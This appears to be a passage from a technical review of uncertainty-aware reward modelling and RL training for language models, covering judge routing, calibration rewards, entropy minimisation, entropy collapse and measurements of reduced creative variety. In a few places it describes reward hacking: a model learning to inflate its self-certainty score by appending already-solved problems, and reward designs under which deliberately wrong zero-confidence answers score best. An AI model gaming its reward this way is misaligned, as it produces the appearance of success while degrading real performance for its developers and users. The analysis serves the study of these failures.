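Xu and colleagues tested the rule on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench and on 11,943 comparisons in RM-Bench, which is designed to catch reward models that respond to style instead of content. As a control, they sent the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

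| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

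Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs gave most of the benefit of sending all of them. On its safety questions, however, sending that share of pairs gave 90.0% accuracy when the pairs were uncertain ones and 91.6% when they were chosen at random.

The two methods made equal numbers of calls to the judge, but the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. When 24.1% of RewardBench pairs were sent to it, the whole test took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 with random ones. Routing by uncertainty still did better for the same time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541.

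Xu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts with four replies each. They calculated a reply's advantage as the average difference between its score and those of the other three. The table shows results on three tests in which strong models judge the replies. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

| Training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
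|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward model alone. Sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge added 1.7 percentage points on Arena-Hard and 1.1 on AlpacaEval. These gains may be partly chance, since the table gives no error ranges and sending a few random pairs to a better judge appeared to make the model worse on Arena-Hard. There is therefore much stronger evidence that uncertainty identifies the reward model's mistakes than that correcting them improves the language model.

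### Collecting more human labels

Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people, whose choices could then be added to the reward model's training data. This is a form of active learning, in which a system chooses the examples that people label. *RewardUQ* lists several studies that use active learning to reduce the cost of preference data.

Developers can choose pairs for human comparison by giving each reply's score a range and looking for overlaps. In the earlier example, one standard deviation on either side of the mean gives A a range of 2 to 8 and B a range of 4.4 to 4.6. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear from the scores which reply is better, and a human comparison would be informative. List-style reply C has a range of 8.9 to 9.1, which doesn't overlap with either, so it would not be selected for comparison. Developers also need people to check some confident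 scores, or they will miss the errors that all the reward models share.

Labels chosen without such targeting have sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on how much true reward a model can gain over its starting point:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the chance that a given reply in the data is relevant to a new prompt. If $p = 1$ and $K$ is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by only 38%. The formula also implies that a developer should let the model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows.

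The proof uses a simplified model in which rewards are independent and normally distributed. To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues labeled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labeled pairs. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. But the theory assumes that pairs are chosen without using information about the rewards, so it doesn't directly predict how much targeted labeling would help.

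### Whether the penalty falls on original writing

Xu and colleagues found direct evidence that reward models are less certain about unfamiliar material. In their tests, uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on the reward model's training data, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Those benchmarks cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. Original stories would plausibly get high uncertainty too, since an original story is by definition unlike most of what annotators have compared, but this is an inference.

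If that is right, a penalty can reverse a preference for the better story. Suppose three reward models give a conventional story 6.2, 6.0 and 5.8, and an original one 9, 7 and 5. Their mean scores are 6 and 7, respectively. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean leaves 5.8 for the conventional story and 5 for the original one. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the ideal trained model would write the original story 2.7 times as often as the conventional one without the penalty, but 0.45 times as often with it.

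This harm isn't certain to occur, because the members of an ensemble may all extrapolate in the same way, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with lists. Their scores for an unusual story will then agree and the penalty will be small, though they may all overrate or underrate the story. The penalty is meant to block bad replies like the atypical one in the example from Pan and colleagues, but high uncertainty alone can't distinguish an inventive story from an incoherent one.

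Penalising human disagreement is harder to defend. Suppose half of readers give a poem 9 and half give it 3, while everyone gives a second poem 6. Both average 6, but the penalty would rank the second higher, even though nobody gave it more than 6. More labels would reduce a penalty for ignorance, but a penalty for disagreement would remain even with unlimited data. For creative requests, a developer therefore has good reason to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately and penalise only ignorance, if at all.

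The KL penalty, an alternative to an uncertainty penalty, also affects variety. Coste and colleagues could use a KL penalty one-twentieth as large when they combined it with a cautious ensemble. A weaker KL penalty lets the model write things its starting version rarely wrote, but it also lets training narrow the model's writing to a few high-scoring styles. Coste and colleagues measured reward, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

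The other responses to uncertainty should affect original writing differently. A penalty can push a reply's score below average and teach the model to avoid it. Reducing the reply's weight, as Pan and colleagues do, mostly stops the model from learning from it. A stronger judge can recognise a good story unlike those in the reward model's training data, unless the judge gives typical text higher scores. Human labels supply the information the reward model lacks, provided that the annotators see unusual writing.

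Hahami and colleagues also derive a sign-reversed version of their formula, in which uncertainty raises the score. With $\beta = 1$, reply A would get 6.95 instead of 3.05. Rewarding uncertain replies during training would encourage reward hacking, but a developer could use the raised scores to decide which stories to show annotators.

To test whether a particular penalty harms original writing, a developer could have readers rate stories for quality and, separately, for originality. The penalty should not lower the scores of original stories more than those of conventional stories with the same quality rating. The test should include some stories that are original but bad, to check that removing the penalty wouldn't simply reward strangeness.

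## Training a model to be confident or to state its confidence

Reinforcement learning can act directly on a model's uncertainty, either to narrow its distribution so that it gives its most likely answer more often, or to make its stated confidence accurate. Suppose six of ten sampled answers to the Super Bowl question correctly name the Bears. Training that narrows the distribution might make all ten name the Bears. Training for accurate confidence might leave the answers alone and have the model state 60% confidence whenever it answers "Bears". If the model's most likely answer had been the Patriots, narrowing could have made all ten answers wrong.

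### Paying for accurate confidence

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it rewards guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence $q$ along with its answer, and the reward is correctness minus the squared error of that confidence:

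$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is known as the Brier score. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the average reward depends on the stated confidence as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
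| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If an answer has a 0.6 probability of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.6. In general, for an answer with probability $p$ of being right and a stated confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, which is highest at $q = p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

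If the reward contained only the squared error, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. The same strategy works if the reward also counts correctness but uses a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one. An honest answer with a 0.6 chance of being right would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberate mistake would earn 0. The proof therefore requires a penalty with an upper limit.

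Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that low confidence would often be justified. The table compares RLCR with standard training, which rewards only correctness, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the standard model's answers. The last two columns show averages over six datasets not used in training.

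| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Standard training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Standard training plus judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar tasks the error was still 0.21, too high to treat the model's stated confidence as a probability. Standard training left the model worse calibrated on those tasks than the base model, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance for finding mistakes. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tasks.

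Training on mathematics problems with RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. The separate judge also reached 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. A builder who can run a second model may therefore prefer the judge for a narrow task.

RLCR models write a short analysis of their uncertainty before they state their confidence as a number, but most of their improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the standard model to write such an analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they left the analysis out of RLCR's replies, the error was 0.09 and the average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and adds the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

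RLCR doesn't in itself favour one good answer over another. If the answer check accepts any desert animal, "camel" and "scorpion" both earn the full reward at 100% confidence. If the check accepts only the reference answer, the model learns to report low confidence in valid alternatives. A story has no correct answer to check, so a developer has to use a reward model instead.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence scores

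*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models are biased towards high confidence scores. It tested them on two copies of each reply from a RewardBench sample, one ending with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the reply. Training on such rewards should teach a model to state high confidence whatever its answer. The paper did find that models trained with human feedback mostly reported high scores, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale. The test only added a number to each reply, so it isn't direct evidence that reward models favour confident wording in general.

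They propose two corrections. PPO-M retrains the reward model on replies with random confidence scores attached, so that it learns to prefer high scores on good replies and low scores on bad ones. PPO-C keeps the reward model and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence score $s$ (rescaled to between 0 and 1), scores the rest of the reply as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$:

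$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 1, a good reply with $\hat r = 2$ gets a final reward of 2.8 when the model states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 when it states 0.1. A bad reply with $\hat r = 0$ gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1.

These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first:

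| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human feedback | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Standard | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Standard, with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Calibration got worse only when the training prompts asked for confidence and the uncorrected reward model scored the result, as expected from the bias. Both corrections reduced the calibration error, but neither raised the AUROC above its starting level.

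PPO-C also has a weakness that RLCR avoids. Its reward is linear in $s$, so the average reward is always highest at one end of the scale, never at an honest middle value. A model that expects a slightly above-average score therefore does best by stating full confidence. The formula also treats an above-average reward as a sign of correctness, which it may not be.

### Using the model's own confidence as the reward

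Other developers train models to be more confident, without asking whether the confidence is deserved. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their version Intuitor. It replaces the answer check in GRPO with self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the reply:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

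$L$ is the number of tokens and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Apart from a constant, this is DeepConf's confidence measure, computed over the whole vocabulary. For each problem, the model writes seven solutions, and training makes the ones with above-average self-certainty more probable without using the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. The middle row below shows results from a variant of GRPO that treats the model's most common answer to each problem as correct.

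| Training | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO with most common answers | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on code. After only ten updates, it had reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, both slightly above its final scores.

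In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related method, entropy minimisation, in three ways: fine-tuning a model on its own unlabelled outputs to lower their token entropy, using reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward, and adjusting the raw scores at answer time without changing the weights. On Qwen-7B, the reinforcement learning version matched or outperformed GRPO trained on 60,000 labelled examples. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains for Mistral and Llama models too. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a single unlabelled example and about ten updates produced substantial gains. That model's pretraining data had been screened for test questions, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

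### Why confidence rewards help, and how they entrench errors

A model can improve without learning whether its answers were right, because its most common answer is right more often than a random sample from its distribution. Majority voting works for the same reason. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its average accuracy from 54% to 70%.

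On the 30 hard questions, though, accuracy falls from 40% to zero. Before training, a second sample or a software test could have recovered the right answer. Afterwards the model never produces it, and every estimate based on agreement or token probabilities gives the mistake high confidence. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), which rewards low semantic entropy, warns that a model may overfit to confident wrong answers like this. Its method skips questions with very high or very low semantic entropy, but it would still train on a confident mistake with moderate entropy.

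Longer training seems to make the problem worse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) compared several confidence rewards and found that they helped base models at first, but accuracy later fell below its starting point. Models that already followed instructions gained little. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same early success and later collapse, and that small datasets prevent it.

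A model can also learn to inflate its confidence score. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model, the trained model learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by appending an already-solved problem to its replies. The replies became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the current model avoided this. Plain entropy minimisation collapsed in their experiments but worked in those of Agarwal and colleagues, so success evidently depends on details of the setup.

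Some of the gain from rewarding confidence probably has little to do with confidence, since rewarding the opposite can also help. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH500 when trained only to increase entropy. In the Intuitor experiments, a smaller model scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, because it mostly wrote repetitive nonsense, and 71.1% afterwards. It can't have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence, so training must largely have taught it to use abilities it already had.

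### The loss of entropy during reinforcement learning

Distributions also narrow when the reward is correctness and nobody intended to change the model's confidence. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, observed this across many training runs. Entropy dropped sharply early on, and accuracy stopped improving once little entropy remained. According to *Entropy Collapse*, a set of notes on the paper, the first 200 updates used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the total gain. Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

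$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$, for example, accuracy is 35% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 57% at 0.1 and 60% at zero. The curve predicts that accuracy reaches its maximum, $b - a$, when entropy is zero.

Whether training raises or lowers a model's entropy depends on which choices it rewards. Suppose a model picks between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an entropy of 0.50 nats. If an update rewards the likelier token and raises its probability to 0.9, entropy falls to 0.33. If it rewards the less likely token and raises its probability to 0.3, entropy rises to 0.61. A competent model's likelier choices are usually the good ones, so the first kind of update dominates and entropy keeps falling.

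Later work has found the same decline in entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes entropy falling towards zero under GRPO and similar methods, and in *What Broke & Why* (2026) a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training runs that lost more entropy also produced worse calibration, which suggests that narrowing a model's distribution can make its confidence less accurate.

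The curve describes runs in which nobody intervenes, and a model can become more accurate without losing its entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), documentation that accompanies the code from Cui and colleagues, reports that KL-Cov, a method that restrains updates to the tokens most responsible for the decline, kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO did late in training. Average accuracy over seven mathematics tests still rose, from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 40.6% for a smaller one. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that the underlying entropy estimate relies on an unrealistic assumption and that the method may hold back tokens useful for exploration.

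Token entropy is also an incomplete measure of variety. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues found that agents could keep a stable entropy while reusing the same templates for different inputs. The agents' replies to any one prompt looked varied but barely depended on the prompt.

### One attempt and many attempts

Whether narrowing is a loss depends on how many attempts the user gets. Researchers call the success rate on a single attempt pass@1. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is pass@k, which for a question with success rate $p$ is

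$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Here is an invented model with two questions:

| | Question A | Question B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes the model much more useful to someone who takes its first answer, but much less useful to a mathematician who can run 64 attempts and keep any that passes a proof checker, because the model no longer produces the solution to question B. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) cites evidence from Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning improves pass@1 largely by raising the probability of solutions that the model could already find.

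Pass@k doesn't measure how different a model's successful attempts are. A model can score 100% even if it solves each problem the same way every time. To measure this variety, *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) introduces cover@n, the share of known human methods that appear among a model's correct solutions in $n$ attempts. On one competition problem with four known methods, a conventionally trained model used only one of them in 32 attempts.

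### How rewarding correct answers narrows the range of methods

A correctness reward gives a correct algebraic solution and a correct geometric one the same score, so it is not obvious why training should make one disappear. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) found through direct measurement that differences in reward did not capture differences in meaning between solutions. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar offer a theory that treats training as a gradual shift of probability among complete solutions, and they use it to work out the effects of GRPO, STaR and DPO. STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions, and DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

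The table applies their results to a model that starts with a 0.4 chance of solving a problem by algebra, 0.2 by geometry and 0.4 of getting it wrong.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| STaR | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, without sampling noise | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| DPO, without sampling noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under STaR, the ratio of two correct solutions $a$ and $b$ changes according to

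$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the total probability of correct solutions. The right side is positive whenever $a$ is ahead, so its lead keeps growing until nothing else is left. Under GRPO the right side is zero and the ratio stays at two to one. But each update uses a random batch, which may happen to contain extra algebraic solutions, and nothing pushes the ratio back. Given enough updates, chance alone eliminates one of the methods. DPO evens out the probabilities, but it would do the same for two rewordings of the algebraic solution, so it doesn't specifically protect different methods.

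Entropy in the GRPO row falls from 1.05 to 0.64 nats only because the model has stopped making mistakes; it still uses both methods. A developer who sees entropy fall during training should count the methods used in correct solutions before concluding that the model's solutions have become less varied.

The theory makes strong assumptions. It covers only these three methods, with little or no reward for variety, and gives every solution its own adjustable probability. In a real network, solutions share parameters, so learning one algebraic proof also makes other algebraic proofs more likely. The neutral result for GRPO also depends on the theory's update rule. If each solution has a single adjustable score and training follows the ordinary gradient, a correct solution that comes up twice as often gets an update twice as large, and its lead grows even without noise. GRPO may then narrow the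 range of solutions faster than the theory predicts.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their predictions in a simulation with twelve possible solutions, eight of them correct and grouped into three strategies. STaR settled on one solution almost at once. GRPO took about 4,700 updates to settle with batches of 16, and had not settled after 5,000 with batches of 64. These results agree with the mathematics, but the simulation did not involve training a language model.

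### The proposed remedy

Their remedy adds a reward for variety to the training objective:

$$\lambda\big(\alpha H[p] - \beta Q[p]\big), \qquad Q[p] = \sum_{i,j} k(i,j)\, p_i\, p_j$$

$H$ is the entropy over solutions, and $k(i,j)$ measures how similar two solutions are. Suppose $k$ is 1 for solutions that use the same method and 0 otherwise. A model that divides its probability equally between two algebraic solutions has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a $Q$ of 1. A second model that divides its probability equally between an algebraic and a geometric solution has the same entropy but a $Q$ of 0.5, so it scores better on the objective. The similarity penalty applies only to correct solutions, because otherwise training would also reward new kinds of incorrect solutions.

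The weights need care. Once training settles, the probability of a wrong solution relative to a correct one is

$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{right}}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1 - d}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $d$ is the strength of the similarity penalty and $\varepsilon$ the total weight on entropy. With $d = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each wrong solution is about a thousandth as likely as a correct one. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is a quarter as likely. If $d$ exceeds 1, wrong solutions become more likely than correct ones.

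In the simulation, a wide range of weights kept all three strategies with almost no errors. An entropy reward alone also kept all three, so the simulation is only weak evidence that the similarity term is necessary. That term also requires a way to tell whether two solutions use different methods, which is harder for real proofs than for twelve labelled items.

Experiments on language models fit the general account but do not settle its details. The account would predict the missing methods in *Rewarding the Rare*, but they come from one problem. In *DSDR* (2026), a model trained with a reward for variety solved one problem in 7 of 16 attempts, against 2 for a model trained without it, and its correct solutions used different approaches. This is also a single case, and it shows higher accuracy as well as more variety. A sharper test would train the same language model with STaR, GRPO and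 DPO, vary the batch size, and count the distinct methods among its correct solutions. The theory predicts that larger batches should delay the loss of variety under GRPO but barely affect it under STaR.

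## Measuring whether aligned models write with less variety

If training makes a model's solutions to a maths problem more alike, it may do the same to its stories. The argument that uncertainty methods harm creative writing runs as follows:

1. Methods that act on uncertainty narrow a model's outputs.
2. Creative writing needs a wide range of outputs.
3. Developers use one model for both factual and creative work.
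4. So the methods that make a model more reliable on facts make it a worse writer.

Sui (2026) argues in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* that developers train models away from uncertain outputs to prevent hallucinations, and that literature depends on the uncertainty they remove. The argument works only if "narrow" and "wide" refer to the same thing throughout, but they often refer to different things.

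### What narrows a model's outputs

Many of the methods in earlier sections, such as abstention filters, guard models and rules for ending a reasoning trace, use an uncertainty estimate without changing the model's probabilities. They can still reduce the variety that users see, as when a majority vote returns the same answer every time. But an operator can switch them off for a story request and get the model's full range of outputs back.

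Training changes the model's probabilities, so it affects every later sample. Entropy minimisation is designed to narrow the distribution, but RLCR, which rewards accurate stated confidence, does not inherently favour one good answer over another. The argument therefore applies to some training methods much more than to others.

Ordinary post-training, which uses no uncertainty estimates, also makes outputs less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. For each version, they sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. They converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's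 variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models. Instruct was trained on data from more sources and lost less variety at that stage, but the two aren't directly comparable because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and lost little variety. Its loss was milder than the entropy loss in the previous section, but the measure here was differences in meaning, averaged over many kinds of task.

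Fine-tuning and preference training thus account for most of the narrowing in Think and Instruct. Sui attributes the narrowing to training for factual accuracy. This may still be partly right, but comparing base and post-trained models can't confirm it because post-training changes so much at once.

### Ambiguity for the reader and entropy in the model

The claim that creative writing needs uncertainty has a long history in literary criticism, which Sui reviews. Keats praised the writer who can remain in doubt without reaching for facts. Roman Ingarden described "spots of indeterminacy", places where a text leaves something undefined for the reader to complete. Wolfgang Iser called these places "gaps" and argued that they draw the reader into making the story. William Empson argued that a poem gains from ambiguity because the reader holds conflicting meanings in mind at once. Umberto Eco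 linked works that are open to several interpretations with higher information content and entropy.

Sui concludes that a model trained to be clear and unambiguous loses something that literature needs. That is plausible for a model that explains every motive and resolves every conflict. But most of these critics were writing about a reader's uncertainty over what a text means, whereas entropy measures a model's uncertainty over which token comes next. A page of random dictionary words has very high surprisal but gives the reader nothing to interpret. "She set out two cups, then put one back" uses ordinary words in a predictable order but leaves the reader wondering who isn't coming.

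Randomness is therefore a poor substitute for originality. In Sui's temperature test, Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.5 wrote text that was more surprising than the human stories but incoherent. Sui acknowledges that token-level measures cannot fully separate constructive ambiguity from text to which a model merely assigns low probability. They also do not capture suspense, which depends on when a story reveals its events.

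The critics' point also concerns a single text. A novel can be highly ambiguous in Empson's sense even though its author publishes only one version. Variety between versions matters because many people send similar requests to the same model, and they may want different stories.

### Three kinds of variety

A study of whether models write with less variety may measure any of three things:

- **Surprise within a text** is how hard each word or turn of the story is to predict from what came before.
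- **Variety across samples** is how much one model's replies to the same prompt differ.
- **Sameness across models** is how far different models give the same replies.

These can differ. Suppose five models each write ten stories for one prompt, and we sort the stories by plot and calculate the entropy in nats.

| What the models write | Entropy for one model | Entropy for all 50 stories |
|---|---|---|
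| Each writes the same five plots twice | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Each repeats a single plot of its own | 0 | 1.61 |
| All repeat the same plot | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, a user of any one model gets plenty of variety, but switching models adds none. In the second, each user gets one plot over and over, although the fifty stories together are as varied as in the first case. The prose could be surprising or predictable in any of the three cases.

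Uncertainty methods relate most directly to variety across samples, because many of them measure uncertainty by sampling. Sui's main experiment instead measures surprise within a text.

### Scoring human and model sentences

Sui used short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 2010 and 2019, and stories from *Tell-Me-A-Story*, a collection from workshops for skilled writers. The experiment covered 28 open-weight models, counting base and post-trained versions separately, and had four steps:

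1. Give the model a story up to a certain sentence.
2. Have it write a continuation with exactly as many tokens as the author's next sentence, at temperature 1 and without excluding unlikely tokens.
3. Use the same model to calculate the average surprisal per token of both the author's sentence and its own.
4. Repeat for the later sentences of the story, always supplying everything the author had written so far.

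The human authors' sentences were 2.03 to 3.90 times as surprising as the models' sentences. The software returned exact probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so Sui estimated the rest. These estimates probably understate how surprising the human text is.

Sui compared base and instruction-tuned versions of 11 models on both sets of stories. The ratio was significantly larger for the instruction-tuned version in 18 of the 22 comparisons. The table shows results for five of these models on the *New Yorker* stories. The last two columns give the surprisal of the model's own sentences in nats per token.

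| Model | Human-to-model ratio, base | Ratio, post-trained | Own surprisal, base | Own surprisal, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

Llama and Mistral are the exceptions. Their ratios barely moved and their own sentences became slightly more surprising, so post-training evidently doesn't have to make a model's prose more predictable. Post-training also had less effect on the ratio in larger models, raising it by 38% in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 but by only 8% in the 32-billion version. Training a model to reason before it answers widened the gap over the base model in all six comparisons.

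### Why a large ratio doesn't prove low entropy

The ratio can't establish Sui's conclusion that the models' stories have two to four times lower entropy than human ones. The surprisal of human text under a model is a cross-entropy, so by the formula from Tomov and colleagues it combines the entropy of human writing with a divergence that grows as the model predicts human writing less well. When the model scores its own sentences, the divergence is zero because the sentences come from the same distribution used to score them.

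Suppose a story can continue in two ways. Human writers choose the first 80% of the time, and the model chooses the second 80% of the time. Both have an entropy of 0.50 nats, so they're equally varied. But the model assigns human choices an average surprisal of 1.33 nats, which is 2.7 times that entropy. A ratio in Sui's range can therefore arise without any difference in entropy.

The model's surprisal on its own sentences is better evidence, because it directly estimates the model's entropy per token. On the *New Yorker* stories, it fell after post-training in nine of the 11 models, by about 7 to 33%. Most of these models did narrow, then, but much less than the headline ratio suggests. For Gemma-3-4B, the ratio grew partly because the model's own prose became more predictable and partly because the model became worse at predicting human text, whose surprisal rose from roughly 2.5 to 2.9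 nats.

Sui offers two replies to the scoring problem. One is to rely on a different measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which calculates how much the earlier story helps to predict a sentence:

$$\text{PMI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\log P(t_i \mid \text{story}, t_{<i}) - \log P(t_i \mid t_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $t_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A word with a probability of 0.5 given the story and 0.05 without it contributes $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Rare words are improbable either way, so they don't distort the measure much. In every case, the models' sentences had a PMI 1.44 to 2.60 nats higher than the authors', meaning they followed more predictably from the story so far.

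Sui argues that the subtraction also cancels a model's advantage in scoring its own text, but it doesn't cancel it completely. In the example with two continuations, if the model would give each a probability of 0.5 without the story, the average PMI is 0.19 for the model's choices and −0.64 for the human ones, although the two are equally varied. The advantage remains because the model drew its sentence from its probabilities with the story, not from those without it.

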